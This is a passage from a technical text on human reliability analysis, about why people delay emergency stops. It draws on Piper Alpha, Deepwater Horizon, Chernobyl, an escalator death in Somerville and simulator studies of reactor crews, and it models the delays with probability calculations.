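| Source of error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
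|---|---|---|
| Competing goals lead to a wrong conclusion | 0.0089 | 0.17 |
| Tolerating an out-of-range reading, minor consequence | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| Tolerating an out-of-range reading, moderate consequence | 0.0023 | 0.15 |
| Circumventing a procedure, minor consequence | 0.00033 | 0.086 |
| Circumventing a procedure, potentially catastrophic consequence | 0.00006 | 0.075 |

The analyst rates 11 performance shaping factors (PSFs) and combines them into a weighted score to place a particular crew between the two ends. The estimates fall as the consequences of the error get worse. This assumes that people appreciate those consequences, but the pilots in the Foundation's survey often did not.

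All of INTENT's numbers come from expert judgement. Gertman and colleagues considered an established method for eliciting the estimates but abandoned it, partly because it needed comparable tasks with known failure rates and they could find none. The ranges are also wide, with the worst case for competing goals 19 times the best. INTENT's main contribution was to make analysts consider reluctance, since leaving it out of an analysis in effect sets its probability to zero.

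As with THERP's estimate for the manual trip, a low HEP for a trained action can leave out the crews who decide to wait. Feed-and-bleed was easy to carry out from the control room, and the supervisor had practised it on a simulator and trusted it, so 0.015 was a plausible figure for getting it wrong. If w is the probability that the crew wait too long, the total is

P(failure) = w + (1 − w) × 0.015

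If w takes INTENT's range for competing goals, the total runs from 0.024 to 0.18. The NRC's revised figure of 0.10 lies inside that range and corresponds to about 9% of crews waiting too long. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both figures are judgements.

Reluctance needs its own branch in the event tree, because treating competing goals as a PSF and multiplying the HEP by it can mislead when the equipment changes. A factor of about 7 would turn 0.015 into 0.10, the same result as adding the 9% separately. But if the plant then installed better switches that cut the chance of a mistake to 0.0015, multiplying by 7 would give 0.01, as if the switches had made the crew more willing to contaminate the building. Adding the 9% separately would give 0.088, which is far more believable. SPAR-H has no separate PSF for reluctance, so an analyst has to fit it under stress or work processes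 and multiply.

### Making a stop easier to choose

The NRC investigators expected operators to feel a "natural reluctance" to take any action with major economic consequences, and to use up time looking for alternatives. They recommended that procedures for such actions give precise and clear instructions. One suggestion for Davis-Besse was to start feed-and-bleed when the temperature in the pipe leaving the reactor, which operators could read directly, reached a set value. A rule like this lets people weigh C against L before an emergency, rather than while they are waiting for a pump to restart.

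The go-around figures suggest that a clear rule is not enough if the people who must follow it think it is unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts for unstable approaches and landings, which they think could be the most effective single measure. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew.

The project's proposed guidelines separate the definition of a stable approach from the criteria for going around, partly so that crews are no longer required to make go-arounds that achieve little. A narrower rule could produce more useful go-arounds than a broad one. If it covered only the 50 worst of every 10,000 approaches and crews obeyed it 60% of the time, it would produce 30 go-arounds, all from dangerous approaches, compared with 12 from approaches of every kind under the present rule. These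 numbers are hypothetical. The project's reviewers wanted airlines to try the new guidelines in operation before the Foundation adopted them.

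## Who has the authority to stop, and who uses it

A pilot on an unstable approach has undisputed authority to go around. In other emergencies, the people who could stop the process doubt that the decision is theirs, as the managers of two oil platforms did during the Piper Alpha fire in 1988. Sometimes so many people share the authority that each can leave the decision to someone else. In 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a stop button that any of them could have pressed.

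### The platforms connected to Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was one of several North Sea platforms that shared pipelines. Occidental operated Piper and its neighbour Claymore, and Texaco operated Tartan. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper restarted a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded at about 22:00. Of the 226 people on the platform, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

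An operator in Piper's control room pressed the emergency stop just after the explosion, then escaped. This shut down Piper's own production. But the gas pipelines to other platforms were still full and under pressure, and Claymore and Tartan kept producing. IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives the times at which three of the gas lines burst:

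| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | Gas explodes on Piper |
| 22:04 | Piper's radio operator sends the first mayday |
| 22:06 | Oil pipes on Piper burst and a large oil fire starts |
| Shortly before 22:20 | The managers of Claymore and Tartan learn of the explosion and fire, and decide to wait for orders from Aberdeen |
| 22:20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts |
| About 22:30 | Tartan shuts down its gas line |
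| 22:50 | The gas line to a third platform, MCP-01, bursts |
| 23:20 | The gas line from Claymore bursts. Claymore has received its order to shut down but has not finished releasing the pressure in the line |
| 23:45 | Piper begins to collapse |

According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha*, the crews on the other two platforms, Claymore and Tartan, could see Piper burning but did not believe they had the authority to shut off production. Yet British law had required every offshore installation to have a registered manager since 1971, after an inquiry into the collapse of the Sea Gem rig called for an "unquestioned authority" on board. But each manager was responsible for the people on his own installation, and the danger was on another one. A shutdown would have reduced production on Claymore or Tartan, while any benefit would have gone to Piper. This may help explain why both managers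 looked to Aberdeen for a decision they could have made themselves.

The harm done by the wait is hard to estimate. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, attributes the severity of the accident largely to oil and gas from the ruptured pipelines and to the loss of nearly all of Piper's emergency systems in the first explosion. Pressure from Claymore may have pushed some of the oil back towards Piper through a pipeline that had not sealed properly. The burning oil heated the Tartan gas line until it burst, so stopping oil production early might have made the fire smaller. However, the first gas rupture came only 14 minutes after the oil fire started, and the two managers learned of the fire near the end of that period.

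A prompt shutdown would have had even less effect on the gas already in the lines. A report that Occidental commissioned in 1986 had warned that the lines would take hours to depressurise. If a line lost half its pressure every two hours, an hour of venting would still leave 71% of it. The delay after 22:20 probably fed the later stages of the fire, while men were still alive on the platform, but it is unlikely to have caused the first rupture. The Press and Journal suggests that the original fire might have subsided or been put out if the flow had stopped. Putting it out would have been hard, because the crew had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual and nobody could reach them after the explosion.

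The government set up a public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen a week after the disaster. The government published the report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). The inquiry traced the first leak to the maintenance work on the pump and its safety valve. Its recommendations led to a rule requiring operators to submit a safety case, a document that sets out an installation's hazards and how the operator controls them.

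### When several people must act

As with Piper's neighbours, a stop can depend on several decisions at once. If three platforms are feeding a fire, all three have to stop. If each manager independently has a 0.9 probability of stopping in time, the chance that all three do is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Dependence can help here because managers whoتفollow the same standing order tend to succeed or fail together. If all three follow it, the chance that all of them stop can rise to as much as 0.9. An order to shut down whenever a connected platform sends a mayday would have applied to Claymore and Tartan from 22:04, 16 minutes before the first gas line burst, provided their crews heard the call.

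Asking for permission adds another decision that has to go right. If the manager would choose to stop with probability 0.9 and head office would agree with probability 0.9, the chance of a stop falls to 0.81, and the call also takes time. A second approval does prevent some needless shutdowns. If each would wrongly favour stopping on one ambiguous occasion in ten, and they judge independently, both would do so on only one in a hundred. This protection is most useful when a needless stop is expensive and there is plenty of time. The managers had little need of it because a neighbouring platform was visibly on fire.

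### A stop that anyone may press

Perez uses the escalator's stop button as the simplest case of an emergency stop because the hazard is visible, the button is marked and nobody needs permission to press it.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The machinery caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past in the roughly 18 minutes before someone called the emergency services. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. No rider pressed the stop button. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

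The MBTA then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. Other local bodies gave similar advice, including the City of Cambridge, whose *Escalator Safety* (June 2026) told riders at nearby Porter station to note where the buttons were before stepping on.

On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). This time a rider stopped the escalator within about two minutes, and the woman escaped with a hand injury.

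The campaign may have made the difference, but two events are very weak evidence for it. If riders had a 50% chance of stopping the escalator in time on both occasions, a failure followed by a success would still happen one time in four. Assuming every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of that sequence is 1/6 if the rate stayed the same and 1/4 if the two rates were unrelated. The evidence therefore favours a change by only 1.5 to 1.

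The circumstances also differed. In WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the MBTA says that the person directly ahead of the woman pressed the button as she reached the bottom, whereas most of the people who passed McCluskey came across him after he had fallen. News coverage of his death could also have taught riders about the button without any campaign.

### How much each extra person adds

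An emergency stop seems safer if more people can use it. If each of n people independently fails to press the button with probability h, the chance that all of them fail is hⁿ. With h at 0.5, twelve people would all fail about once in 4,000 cases. If each had only a 20% chance of pressing it, all twelve would fail about 7% of the time.

The riders at Davis station could all have failed for the same reason, such as not knowing about the button or thinking that only staff could use it. Let d be the probability that some such reason stops everyone. Then

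P(nobody stops) = d + (1 − d)hⁿ

This probability never falls below d, no matter how many riders are present, so d acts like the floors in THERP's dependence formulas. A poster about the button could reduce d.

People may also hold back because they expect someone else to act. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that pressing the button costs a rider c in delay, embarrassment or fear of blame, and that the rider values the victim's rescue at b, which is larger. A rider who is alone will press it. If there are n riders who cannot see what the others are doing, each may gamble that someone else will press. Let q be the probability that any one of them holds back. The riders have no reason to change their behaviour when pressing and waiting are equally attractive:

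b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the chance that nobody presses is

qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

In the table, h is 0.5, d is 0.1 and c is a tenth of b. The figures are the probability that nobody stops the escalator:

| People present | Independent | Possible shared reason | Volunteer's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
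| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In the last column, adding people makes a stop less likely, but an analyst who assumed that people decide independently would predict that it makes a stop more likely.

The model simplifies how bystanders decide, and it fits Davis station imperfectly. People went past for more than 20 minutes, and anyone who looked could see that the escalator was still running, so nobody had pressed the button. They could still have assumed that help was on its way. Other research suggests that bystanders are more willing to act than the model predicts. Perez cites a study of security camera footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But stepping into a fight is different from finding a button, and someone can want to help without thinking of the button, as seems to have happened with the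 two people who pulled at McCluskey.

### The cost of letting everyone stop

When anyone can trigger a stop, needless stops can far outnumber necessary ones, even if each person is very unlikely to trigger one needlessly. Suppose 10,000 riders use an escalator each day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the stop button without cause. That produces between three and four needless stops a year. If the escalator traps someone once in ten years, there will be about 37 needless stops for each necessary one.

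Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Perez recounts that it ordered prominent signs after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London's railway byelaws let anyone press the buttons but allow a fine for doing so without reasonable cause. A fine deters pranks, but it could also raise c for an honest rider who is unsure whether the situation is serious enough.

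Perez explains that closing a valve or cutting power at a refinery without regard to the state of the process can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. A plant therefore has to shut down in a set order, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, the Supreme Court recognised a narrower right for other employees to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but refusing does not shut down the plant.

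### California's refinery rule and stop-work authority

California gave refinery workers more say in shutdowns after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery standard requires employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. A worker who notices a problem can therefore raise it without knowing how to shut the unit down safely, and the operator does not need a manager's approval.

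The rule helps only if the operator listens. Suppose the operator recognises a danger in time in 80% of cases, and another employee recognises it in half of the rest. If that employee could shut the unit down directly, the total would be 90%. If the employee can only recommend a shutdown, and the operator agrees in time on 60% of those occasions, the total is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.86

or 86%. The 60% is the hardest number to defend, because the person weighing the recommendation is the one who has just missed the danger. An operator who has already explained away a strange reading may explain away a colleague's warning too.

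Government agencies can also stop a plant, but usually too slowly to help in an emergency. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The European Union's Seveso Directive requires member states to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers suit a known defect, such as a disabled protective system, better than a fire that people must respond to within minutes.

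Offshore companies use stop-work authority, which allows any worker to halt a job that looks unsafe. The job may be a crane lift or a repair, where the danger is easy to see and a mistaken stop causes little disruption. Shutting down a whole platform is a much larger decision, and a worker who can halt a repair may still need to persuade the manager to stop production. An analyst should therefore distinguish between the two kinds of authority.

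A written right to stop is poor evidence that people will use it. Airline crews also have that right but seldom use it on unstable approaches. The rate of use at refineries and on platforms is harder to measure, because a company can count the jobs workers halted but not the occasions when someone saw a hazard and kept quiet. A year without any stops could mean the work was safe or people were afraid to speak up.

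A company could measure how often workers stop a hazardous job by staging harmless hazards and counting how many workers halt the work. If workers stopped 12 out of 20 staged jobs, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 39% to 78%. This estimate would be imprecise and a poor guide to shutdowns that cost far more than a staged job, but it would still be a better basis for a human error probability than the existence of a stop-work rule.

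## Disabled protections and a late disconnect on Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, Joseph Keith was aboard Transocean's floating rig Deepwater Horizon, monitoring the fluid flowing into and out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew were pumping drilling mud between so many tanks that he could not follow the volumes properly, but he did not order them to stop. He later testified that he "just didn't think of it at the time", according to the second volume of the US government's joint investigation, available from BSEE, the federal offshore safety regulator. Gas from the well exploded on the rig before 10 p.m. Eleven people died, and oil escaped into the Gulf for 87 days.

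### The misread pressure test

The crew had finished drilling and were preparing to leave the well. The weight of heavy mud had been holding back the oil and gas, and they were about to replace much of the mud with seawater. Only the cement at the bottom and the blowout preventer on the seabed would then keep the well closed. To test the cement, they lowered the pressure in the well and watched for anything flowing in.

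The crew could measure the pressure through the drill pipe or through a separate pipe, the kill line. Both led to the same closed space, so if both were full of seawater, the two readings should have matched. But the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi, while the pressure in the kill line reached only 140 psi. The crew then opened the kill line, saw no flow for 30 minutes, and decided shortly before 8 p.m. that the well had passed the test.

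The kill line's pressure reading may have been misleading. Before the test, the crew had pumped in 454 barrels of a thick fluid, more than twice the usual amount, to keep the mud and seawater apart. BP had chosen leftover material partly to avoid disposing of it onshore. The fluid weighed 16 pounds per gallon, nearly twice as much as seawater. If it had filled 3,600 feet of the roughly 5,000-foot kill line, its extra weight would have hidden the whole 1,400 psi. A plug of the same material could also have hidden the pressure.

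Jason Anderson, a drilling supervisor, attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect" and said it happened every time. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) calls this theory implausible on its face. A BP engineer on shore told one of the company's two managers on the rig that a properly arranged test could not give those two readings, but did not pursue the matter. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and several BP staff thought the absence of flow was enough to pass it. As at Three Mile Island, the crew trusted the more reassuring of two readings that together revealed the problem.

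### Missed signs of flow

In this timeline, the times up to 9:30 and those of the gas alarms and general alarm come from BSEE. The rest come from the National Commission.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:58 | Flow out of the well increases, and tank levels rise by about 100 barrels in 15 minutes |
| 9:09 | The crew stop the pumps, but the well keeps flowing |
| 9:10 | The crew send the returning fluid overboard, which bypasses a flow meter |
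| 9:30 | The driller notices a pressure difference and stops the pumps to investigate |
| 9:40 to 9:43 | Mud reaches the rig floor, and the crew start to close the blowout preventer |
| 9:48 | Gas alarms appear on the bridge |
| 9:49 | The first explosion |
| 9:56 | A supervisor activates the emergency disconnect |
| About 10:00 | The general alarm sounds |

The best chance to stop the accident came at 9:30. The Commission's lawyers concluded that the crew would have prevented the blowout by closing the preventer before investigating, because the gas was still below it. Instead, the crew spent about ten minutes trying to explain the pressures. They would have lost some rig time by closing the preventer, but they could have reopened it, so under the stopping rule even a small chance of a blowout justified closing it.

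Delay was especially dangerous because gas expands as it rises. Once it passes the blowout preventer, it reaches the rig within minutes, and nothing on the seabed can stop it.

As at Salem, the crew's response time depends on which event it is measured from. They began closing the preventer within about three minutes of seeing mud on the rig floor, but about three-quarters of an hour after the first sign that the well was flowing.

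On 8 March, the same well had flowed for 30 minutes before anyone noticed, and ten of the eleven people on duty then were also on duty on 20 April. After the March event, BP advised its staff to discuss any warning sign, however subtle, and to accept some false alarms. The crew did not keep to this advice once they believed that the well had passed its pressure test. That belief gave them a reason to look for harmless explanations.

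After mud reached the rig floor, the crew also had to choose where to send the flow. They sent it to the mud gas separator, a tank that vents gas above the rig and can handle only small amounts. The blowout quickly overwhelmed it. Sending the flow overboard might not have prevented an explosion, but the Commission's lawyers think it would probably have given the crew more time. Transocean's procedure for gas in the riser mentioned the overboard line only at its ninth step.

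### Would an earlier disconnect have worked?

After the explosions, Chris Pleasant, who supervised the rig's seabed equipment, hurried to the bridge and said he was going to disconnect. The captain told him to calm down and that they were not disconnecting. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), BP's manager at the control panel first told Pleasant the crew had shut the well, then agreed that he should press the disconnect button. The panel showed the correct sequence, but there was no hydraulic power and the rig stayed attached.

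The argument on the bridge probably made no difference. The National Commission found that the explosion had probably already damaged the cables that carried the signal to the preventer. If so, Pleasant's attempt to disconnect would have failed at 9:50, as it did at 9:56.

Between 9:43 and 9:49 the cables were probably still intact. The disconnect sequence takes about a minute, so the crew had time to complete it before the first explosion. Unlatching the riser should have cut off further supply of gas to the rig, even if the well kept flowing into the sea. But a large volume of gas was already above the preventer and would have kept rising. An earlier disconnect might therefore have reduced the fire without preventing the first explosion.

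The blades that cut the pipe and seal the well might also have failed. In a 2002 study for the regulator, only three of six such devices cut drill pipe under realistic conditions. With so few tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 88%. The Deepwater Horizon's blades had cut pipe in at least two earlier tests, though not in a flowing well.

The preventer also had an automatic backup designed to close the blades if the preventer lost power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Executive Summary* (2016) concludes that the explosion probably triggered this backup, but that it failed to seal the well. *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* (Mufson, 2014) explains the board's theory that the pipe had buckled and was off-centre, so the blades punctured it instead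 of cutting cleanly through it. BP's own investigation concluded that the blades closed only two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered another system, and the oil kept flowing after that too.

In an account published by MarineLink, Transocean said the crew had maintained and operated the preventer properly, but the force of the flow from the well bent the pipe inside it. The Chemical Safety Board agreed that the pipe had bent but also found maintenance problems. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* lists two wiring errors and two battery failures in the controls for the blades. One wiring error had drained a battery and disabled one of the two control units. Such faults fall under the first of the five conditions, that the stop is available, because they existed before anyone needed the preventer.

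The most damaging human delay therefore came before the first explosion, when the crew did not understand what was happening in the well. Petro-HRA's analysis of a drive-off starts with an alarm that the rig is moving, but the crew at Macondo had no cue that clear. The industry generally regarded the disconnect as a way to free a rig that could no longer hold its position, not as a response to a blowout.

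### Who could order the disconnect

The offshore installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to a well, and the captain commanded it when it was moving or in an emergency. The U.S. Coast Guard traced this arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, which had registered the rig in the wrong class of vessel.

The emergency should have put the captain in charge, but nobody announced a change of command. According to the Coast Guard, the installation manager reached the bridge about five minutes after Pleasant had pressed the button. The captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order, and Pleasant replied that he had already done it. The National Commission's lawyers say instead that the manager had backed Pleasant's decision. In either case, the captain did not know that he had the authority to disconnect on his own. The managers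 of the platforms near Piper Alpha also looked for permission that they did not need.

Transocean's emergency manual gave the captain no defined role in a disconnect, and the company's procedures assigned the task to Anderson. BSEE found no evidence that anyone tried to disconnect from the driller's panel. The drilling crew were best placed to judge the state of the well, which is a good reason to give them the decision, but they were also the most likely to die in a blowout. Anderson was last seen on the drill floor. An analyst who counted the bridge as an independent backup would have had to ask whether anyone there knew when to act without the drilling crew.

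### The inhibited general alarm

The rig's fire and gas detectors reported to panels on the bridge, in the engine control room and at the driller's station. A separate general alarm could warn everyone on board. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified that Transocean kept detectors in "inhibited" mode, in which they still reported gas to the panels but did not set off the general alarm. In its *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, the trade publication gCaptain gives ordinary reasons for inhibiting detectors, such as smoke in the welding shop and steam from showers.

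Williams had discovered the setting about a year earlier. In testimony quoted in Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig*, he attributed the policy to the offshore installation manager and those below him, who did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* (Hilzenrath, 2010) adds that when Williams reported the setting, his supervisors told him that their orders were to leave it that way.

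As a result, an officer on the bridge had to sound the general alarm by hand. The written procedure was to do so after two or more detectors went off. On 20 April about 20 alarms appeared, all showing the highest level of gas, while the officer was taking calls from the drill floor and the engine control room. She told investigators that "it was a lot to take in", and she sounded the general alarm only after the explosions.

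The engines, which can ignite gas while running, also had to be shut down by hand, because the detectors in their air inlets could only warn the bridge. The officer did not tell the engine control room about the gas or trigger the shutdown, and she had received no training or procedure for doing either. Stopping the engines would also have cut power to the thrusters that held the rig over the well, risking damage to the riser. Whoever made the decision had less than a minute to weigh that risk against the risk of an explosion.

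Fox News' *Rig Worker Fire Alarm System on Gulf Rig Disabled Before Oil Spill* quotes a statement from Transocean defending its practice. The company said a person on the bridge monitored hundreds of individual alarms and sounded the general alarm when conditions required it, so the setting was neither an oversight nor a convenience. It added that too many false alarms can themselves be a safety risk, and that the crew had tested the alarms and all were in good condition.

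The first part of this defence is largely right. The bridge did receive the gas alarms, so the people on watch were still warned, but the setting made everyone else's warning depend on them. The claim about the alarms' condition is weaker. An audit for BP seven months earlier had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order, and Williams described many faulty ones. Williams was suing Transocean when he testified, so both sides had an interest in how the alarms' condition was portrayed.

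An automatic general alarm would have given little extra time, because BSEE estimated that the first explosion came between 30 seconds and a minute after the first gas alarm. People on the drill floor could already see the blowout. Those in the pump room might have used the warning to get out, but nobody can say how many would have reached safety.

### The control panel in bypass for five years

Williams also described a bypassed protection in the drill shack, where the driller controlled the blowout preventer. The control panel there could produce sparks, so a fan raised the air pressure inside it to keep gas out. If the pressure fell, an automatic system cut the panel's power. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the crew had switched this system off because opening the panel's doors could also cut the power, and someone then had to restart the panel.

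When Williams questioned the bypass, a supervisor told him that the system had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran that way. The crew had some reason for the bypass, because during a blowout the automatic system could have turned off the panel that the driller needed to close the well. But with the system bypassed, gas could reach live electrical equipment. Investigators could not establish what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether the bypass contributed to the explosion.

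### Why people silence alarms

Suppose a rig has one real emergency a year and two false alarms a week. That makes 104 false alarms for each real one, so

P(real | alarm) = 1/105 ≈ 0.0095

or just under 1%. By the stopping rule, it is still worth getting out of bed whenever ignoring a real emergency would be more than 104 times as bad as losing some sleep, which it plainly would. But people who have got up for nothing 50 times may stop doing this calculation.

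Experiments suggest that people respond less often to less reliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had volunteers work on a task while alarms sounded. The alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and about nine in ten volunteers responded at roughly the same rate. Most of the others responded to nearly all or nearly none of the alarms. A rig crew that behaved like the majority would respond to about one alarm in a hundred.

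That would be a large extrapolation from volunteers who were in no danger. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied air traffic controllers whose equipment warned of possible collisions. Nearly half the warnings were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no less likely to respond. Controllers can check a warning against their own radar display, whereas someone asleep in a cabin has only the alarm.

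One alternative to silencing the alarm is to require two detectors to agree, as the reactor trip with two channels does. Suppose each of two detectors in a room gives 52 false alarms a year, independently, and the general alarm sounds only if both go off within ten minutes of each other. The expected number of false general alarms is then

2 × 52 × 52 × 10/525,600 ≈ 0.1 a year

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. With one real emergency a year, about 90% of general alarms would be genuine. The cost is that either detector can now prevent a necessary alarm. If each misses 5% of real gas leaks, the pair misses nearly 10%. The calculation also fails if one cause, such as welding smoke, sets off both detectors.

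### Adding bypass time to the probability of failure

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a protective function usually describes equipment that is switched on. If the function is in bypass for a fraction f of the time, the chance that it will not work when needed is

f + (1 − f) × PFD

If a gas shutdown with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 is in bypass for three weeks a year, the fraction of time it is bypassed, f, is 0.058. Its total PFD is then 0.067, nearly seven times the original figure. Perfect detectors would reduce the total only to 0.058.

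This assumes that emergencies are no more likely during a bypass than at other times, which is often too optimistic. Crews tend to bypass protections during tests, repairs and startups, when things are more likely to go wrong. If an emergency were three times as likely during those three weeks, 15% of emergencies would happen while the shutdown was bypassed, and the total would rise to about 0.16.

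The calculation is different if someone can still sound an inhibited alarm by hand. While the alarm is inhibited, the chance of no warning is the human error probability (HEP) for failing to sound it in time. That probability would be high with less than a minute available, twenty alarms on the panel and no training.

### Blocked protections at Chernobyl

Operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine also switched off protections before their reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but those protections mattered less than early accounts suggested. *INSAG-7* (1992), a revised account by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling for a test had not affected the outcome. The operators had also blocked a trip that would have shut down the reactor when its turbines stopped, as the plant's rules allowed at low power. That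 trip would have started to insert the control rods about 36 seconds earlier, but the core would already have been in a dangerous state.

The operators had withdrawn nearly all of the control rods, leaving far fewer in the core than the rules required. No automatic trip enforced this limit, so they could break it without bypassing anything.

An operator at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40 a.m., and the power surged within seconds. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully out, water filled the bottom of its channel, and the graphite pushed this water out as the rod came down. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the first movement of the rods increased the reaction at the bottom of the core.

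Designers had known about this effect since tests on another reactor in 1983. With more rods already in the core, the same button would have shut the reactor down normally. The five-condition formula is based on the assumption that the right control makes the plant safer, which was no longer true at Chernobyl by the time the operators pressed the button.

### Permits, logs and time limits

Companies that allow bypasses usually control them with permits, logs and time limits. For a permit, someone has to approve the bypass and specify what will protect the plant in the meantime. The next shift can check the log to see what is switched off. IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in the process industries, requires both a log and substitute protection. American reactor licences also limit how long a plant can run with certain protective equipment out of service.

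A time limit helps most when people forget to end a bypass. Suppose a crew bypasses a protection ten times a year, each time intending to restore it after 12 hours. If they always restore it on time, the protection is off for five days a year, or 1.4% of the time. If they forget to end one bypass in twenty, and an audit every six months finds the forgotten ones after an average of three months, the total rises to about 50 days, or 14%. A timer that ended each bypass after 12 hours would bring it back to 1.4%.

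Good evidence on how well these controls work is hard to collect, because accident reports seldom mention bypasses that were ended on time. The Deepwater Horizon shows how logs and audits can fall short. BP's auditors found that a fire and gas panel in the drill shack was displaying faults and an override that the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about. A week before the explosion, inspectors on a later visit rated the fire detection system in good condition.

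The supervisor knew that the bypass on the blowout preventer's control panel had been in place for five years, and regarded it as normal. If the bypass had expired after a week, someone would have had to renew it about 260 times over that period. They might have signed every time, but each renewal would have given Transocean a chance to ask why opening a door cut the power.

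## How well the estimates match what crews do

HRA's probabilities rest largely on judgement and on data from other tasks, so researchers have tested them by having several teams analyse the same task and by comparing the teams' predictions with how often real crews fail in a simulator.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised an early comparison of analysts' estimates in the 1980s. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) lists fifteen teams from eleven countries, drawn from industry, power companies and licensing bodies. Their estimates differed widely, even between teams that used the same method. Closer agreement would not have shown that the estimates were right. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) compares the problem to grading essays, where two graders can agree on a mark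 and both misjudge what the writer knows. Testing accuracy requires comparing the estimates with how crews perform the task.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, compares the predictions of 13 analysis teams with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale reactor simulator at Halden, Norway. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw any crew results.

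Each crew faced two accidents, a steam generator tube rupture and a total loss of feedwater, each in an easy and a complex version. In the easy version of the tube rupture, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged steam generator. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally point to the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the generator.

The complex loss-of-feedwater scenario resembled the Davis-Besse event of 1985, but was harder because two of the three level readings were false. Simulator problems left only ten crews to analyse. Seven of them did not start feed-and-bleed before the steam generators boiled dry. They had enough time, but they were focused on restoring feedwater and did not stop to work out the real water levels.

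Because there were so few runs, the researchers compared each prediction with a range of plausible HEPs instead of a single observed rate. Seven failures in ten runs put the HEP between about 0.44 and 0.88, with 90% probability. No failures in 14 runs is compatible with an HEP anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. The study could therefore show when estimates for hard tasks were too low, but it could barely test the low estimates that analysts give to easy tasks.

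Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the other methods' predictions differed by a factor of about 100 for the tube rupture and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently high or low, so a regulator cannot treat any of them as a safe upper bound.

Many methods underestimated how likely crews were to fail the hardest tasks. One team, using THERP and its simplified version ASEP, predicted an HEP of 0.02 for the task that half the crews failed. If that HEP were correct and the crews failed independently, the chance of seven or more failures would be about four in a billion. Another team using ASEP predicted an HEP of 0.025 for a task that every crew failed.

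The Halden crews still had to interpret the plant's condition at each step of the symptom-based procedure. Both teams had assumed that a crew had nothing left to diagnose once it entered such a procedure. THERP's defenders similarly argue that a well-rehearsed rule removes most of the indecision.

The predictions erred in the other direction for crews that had already failed once. All seven crews that missed the first deadline for feed-and-bleed still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most teams had used THERP's dependence formulas, and their estimates were too pessimistic. One team predicted a 0.31 probability of failure, which is above the plausible range given no failures in seven. The NRC concluded that analysts should look at what new information reaches the crew after the first failure, and rely less on fixed features such as whether the same people are still on duty.

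### Nine teams and four methods

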